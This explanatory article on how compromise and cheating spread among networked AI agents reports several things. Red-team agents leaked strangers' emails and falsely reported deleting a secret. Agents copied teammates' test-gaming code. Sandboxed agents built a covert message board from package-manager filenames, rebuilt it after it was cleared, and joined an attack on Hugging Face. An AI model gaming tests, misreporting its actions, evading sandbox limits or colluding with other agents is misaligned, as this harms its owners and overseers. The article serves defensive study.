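For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and unrestricted command-line access. It also shared chat channels with its owner, other people and other agents.

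The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as they didn't look obviously harmful. One researcher complained to an agent named Ash about a lost email and said time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but handed over the whole email, which contained the number along with bank and medical details.

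Ash also deleted its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server. False reports like this are a particular problem in a chain of agents, because the next agent may act on the report without being able to check it.

Agents also caused trouble for each other. When a researcher told Ash and an agent named Flux to answer each other's messages, they kept going for about an hour, at their owner's expense. Flux also set up a background job with no end date to check for more messages. In an earlier exchange, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code in the channel so the two could compare code. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

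Some defences worked. Agents refused to hand over their configuration files, and one refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner, although it gave away the owner's email address in the process. Ash and Flux eventually ended their hour-long exchange without help. An attempt to trap Ash in an endless loop of checking files failed because Ash stopped once nothing had changed. The refusals protected owners best when a request was obviously suspicious.

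The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are. Its setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent's channels. Its results are therefore a poor guide to a careful personal installation. They are more relevant to an agent that hires strangers, because it has to give them some way to reach it.

### How cheating spreads

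Bad behaviour can also spread among agents that nobody is attacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass only by writing code that gamed it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that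 even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest work. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

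The planted cheater didn't cause all of this cheating. Only its six neighbours, about 2% of the network, could see its work in that first round, so much of the early cheating probably began elsewhere. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from zero to 14%. The gap between 44% and 2% could also partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods. However, the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, leave little doubt that agents copy each other.

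Cheating didn't always spread. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Claude's result may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

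Warnings also reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, only 12% of the network was cheating after three rounds. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. A warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82% of agents still cheating.

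### From self-replicating prompts to the Hugging Face attack

In 2024 researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm made of text. An email containing the text could make an AI email assistant leak data and copy the text into its own messages, which could do the same to the next assistant. The researchers tested the worm in a laboratory, on models that are now old.

The largest known case of agents drawing others into an attack happened in July 2026 and did not involve such a worm. OpenAI was testing agents on difficult hacking problems, with each agent in a separate sandbox. Greenblatt (2026), of the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they exchanged about 70,000 messages and files.

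Anderson explains that the agents built the board out of filenames in an internal package manager they had broken into. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents rebuilt it. Some of them cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it's unclear how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

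In this attack and in Vaid's networks, agents copied a method because it worked, without instructions to pass it on. A filter designed to catch a worm like Morris II would therefore have had nothing to detect. Deliberate attempts to spread harmful ideas among agents may be easier to stop. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this risk easy to reduce for now, although realistic examples may be hard to simulate.

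### Whether newer models obey strangers' messages

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how its models respond to messages from unknown agents. The model had an ordinary browsing task but no internet connection. It could find a simulated message board with posts that urged it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve improper access. These are the results for runs in which the model found the board:

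| Model | Tried to communicate | Followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement in one generation, especially since OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Astra's runs also included less speculation about contacting other agents. On hacking problems like those in the July tests, such speculation appeared in 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, compared with under 4% for Astra.

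The test is easier than the traveller's situation in one respect, because the browsing task didn't require contact with other agents and a model could stay safe by ignoring the board. OpenAI's dots, which have a rule against dealing with outside agents unless the user asks, never engaged with the board when OpenAI ran the test on them. But the traveller's agent has to answer the hotel's agent and decide which of the hotel's requests to accept. Human testers who attacked dots, sometimes by posing as other agents, found weaknesses. Most of the attacks required a lot of preparation and were hard to repeat, and OpenAI tightened the rules in response.

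### When an outbreak dies out

Whether a compromise spreads depends mainly on how many other agents a compromised agent contacts, k, and on the probability p that it converts each of them into another attacker. On average, it converts R = kp agents. If R is below 1 and every contact is with a new agent, the average size of an outbreak, counting the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

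If a compromised agent contacts five others and converts each with probability 0.1, it converts 0.5 agents on average (R = 0.5), and the average outbreak totals two agents, including the first. If the probability is 0.3, R is 1.5, and each generation is on average 1.5 times the size of the one before. The tenth generation would add about 58 agents on average, for a total of about 171. About 32% of these outbreaks would still die out by chance, but the rest would keep growing until they ran out of new agents to convert.

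Defences can lower k, p or both. The effects in this table are invented, to show how much a partial defence can do when k is 5 and p is 0.3:

| Defence | Contacts (k) | Chance of conversion (p) | R | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | No limit |
| A message firewall stops half the attacks | 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 agents |
| Four in five contacts accept only typed messages | 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.4 agents |
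| Each agent may contact only three others | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 agents |
| Isolation stops half the compromised agents before they contact anyone | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 4 agents |
| Firewall and contact limit together | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.8 agents |

In this example, a firewall has to stop only a little more than a third of attacks to bring R below 1. Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure, which is fair if the aim is to protect one valuable target from a persistent attacker. The same filter could still prevent an epidemic, though it wouldn't help the first victim. Narrower permissions would reduce what each victim loses but not the number of victims.

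These averages can hide large outbreaks when many agents run the same model. Suppose 10% of attack messages work on every copy of a model and the other 90% work on none. The average probability of conversion is still 0.1, but one attack in ten converts all five contacts, then all 25 of theirs, and reaches 781 agents after four steps. Real models fall between this case and one where each attempt succeeds or fails independently, since an attack that works once on a model often, but not always, works again. A network with several different models is safer in this respect, because an agent that resists the message doesn't pass it on.

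### Firewalls, typed messages, contact limits and isolation

A message firewall checks or rewrites what agents send each other. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes a pair of firewalls that reduce each message to what the task requires, and tests them on ConVerse. For the trip, such a firewall might keep the traveller's need for a quiet room in her agent's message to the hotel's agent but remove the medical reason. This protects her privacy. Filtering can also lower p, because a hostile instruction usually has nothing to do with booking a room and would be removed. But a false demand for another $200 deposit is relevant to the booking, so a firewall may let it through. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call such defences only early steps.

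Typed messages are stricter, because the hotel's agent could fill in only fixed fields, such as a price, a number of nights and a yes or no for breakfast. It could still send a false price, but a number can't contain an instruction that tells the next agent to copy it. This should bring p close to zero for attacks that spread through text, as long as no field accepts free text. The drawback is that the hotel's agent couldn't explain an unexpected problem, such as a flooded floor, unless someone had created a field for it.

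Contact limits lower k, but they suit some agents better than others. The traveller's agent may need to contact only five businesses, but a hotel's agent might talk to 200 guests' agents a day. If each guest's agent then contacts five other hotels, one compromised hotel leads on average to 200p × 5p = 1,000p² more. That is 90 hotels if p is 30% and 0.1 if p is 1%, and the outbreak shrinks only if p is below about 3.2%. A busy hotel can't reasonably limit itself to five guests, so its agent needs a much lower p. It could, for example, use typed messages, or start a fresh context for each guest so that one guest's message can't influence its replies to the rest.

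Vaid's results give some support to starting agents with fresh contexts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39%. Most of the bad influence disappeared with the old context, but the notes may have carried some of it over.

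Isolation also depends on what the agents share. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they could all reach the same package manager, and that was enough for them to set up a message board. The traveller's agent and the next guest's agent may never exchange a message, yet both read the hotel's reviews and search the same registry. A hostile review or tool description there could reach thousands of agents, and limiting direct contact between agents wouldn't reduce that number.
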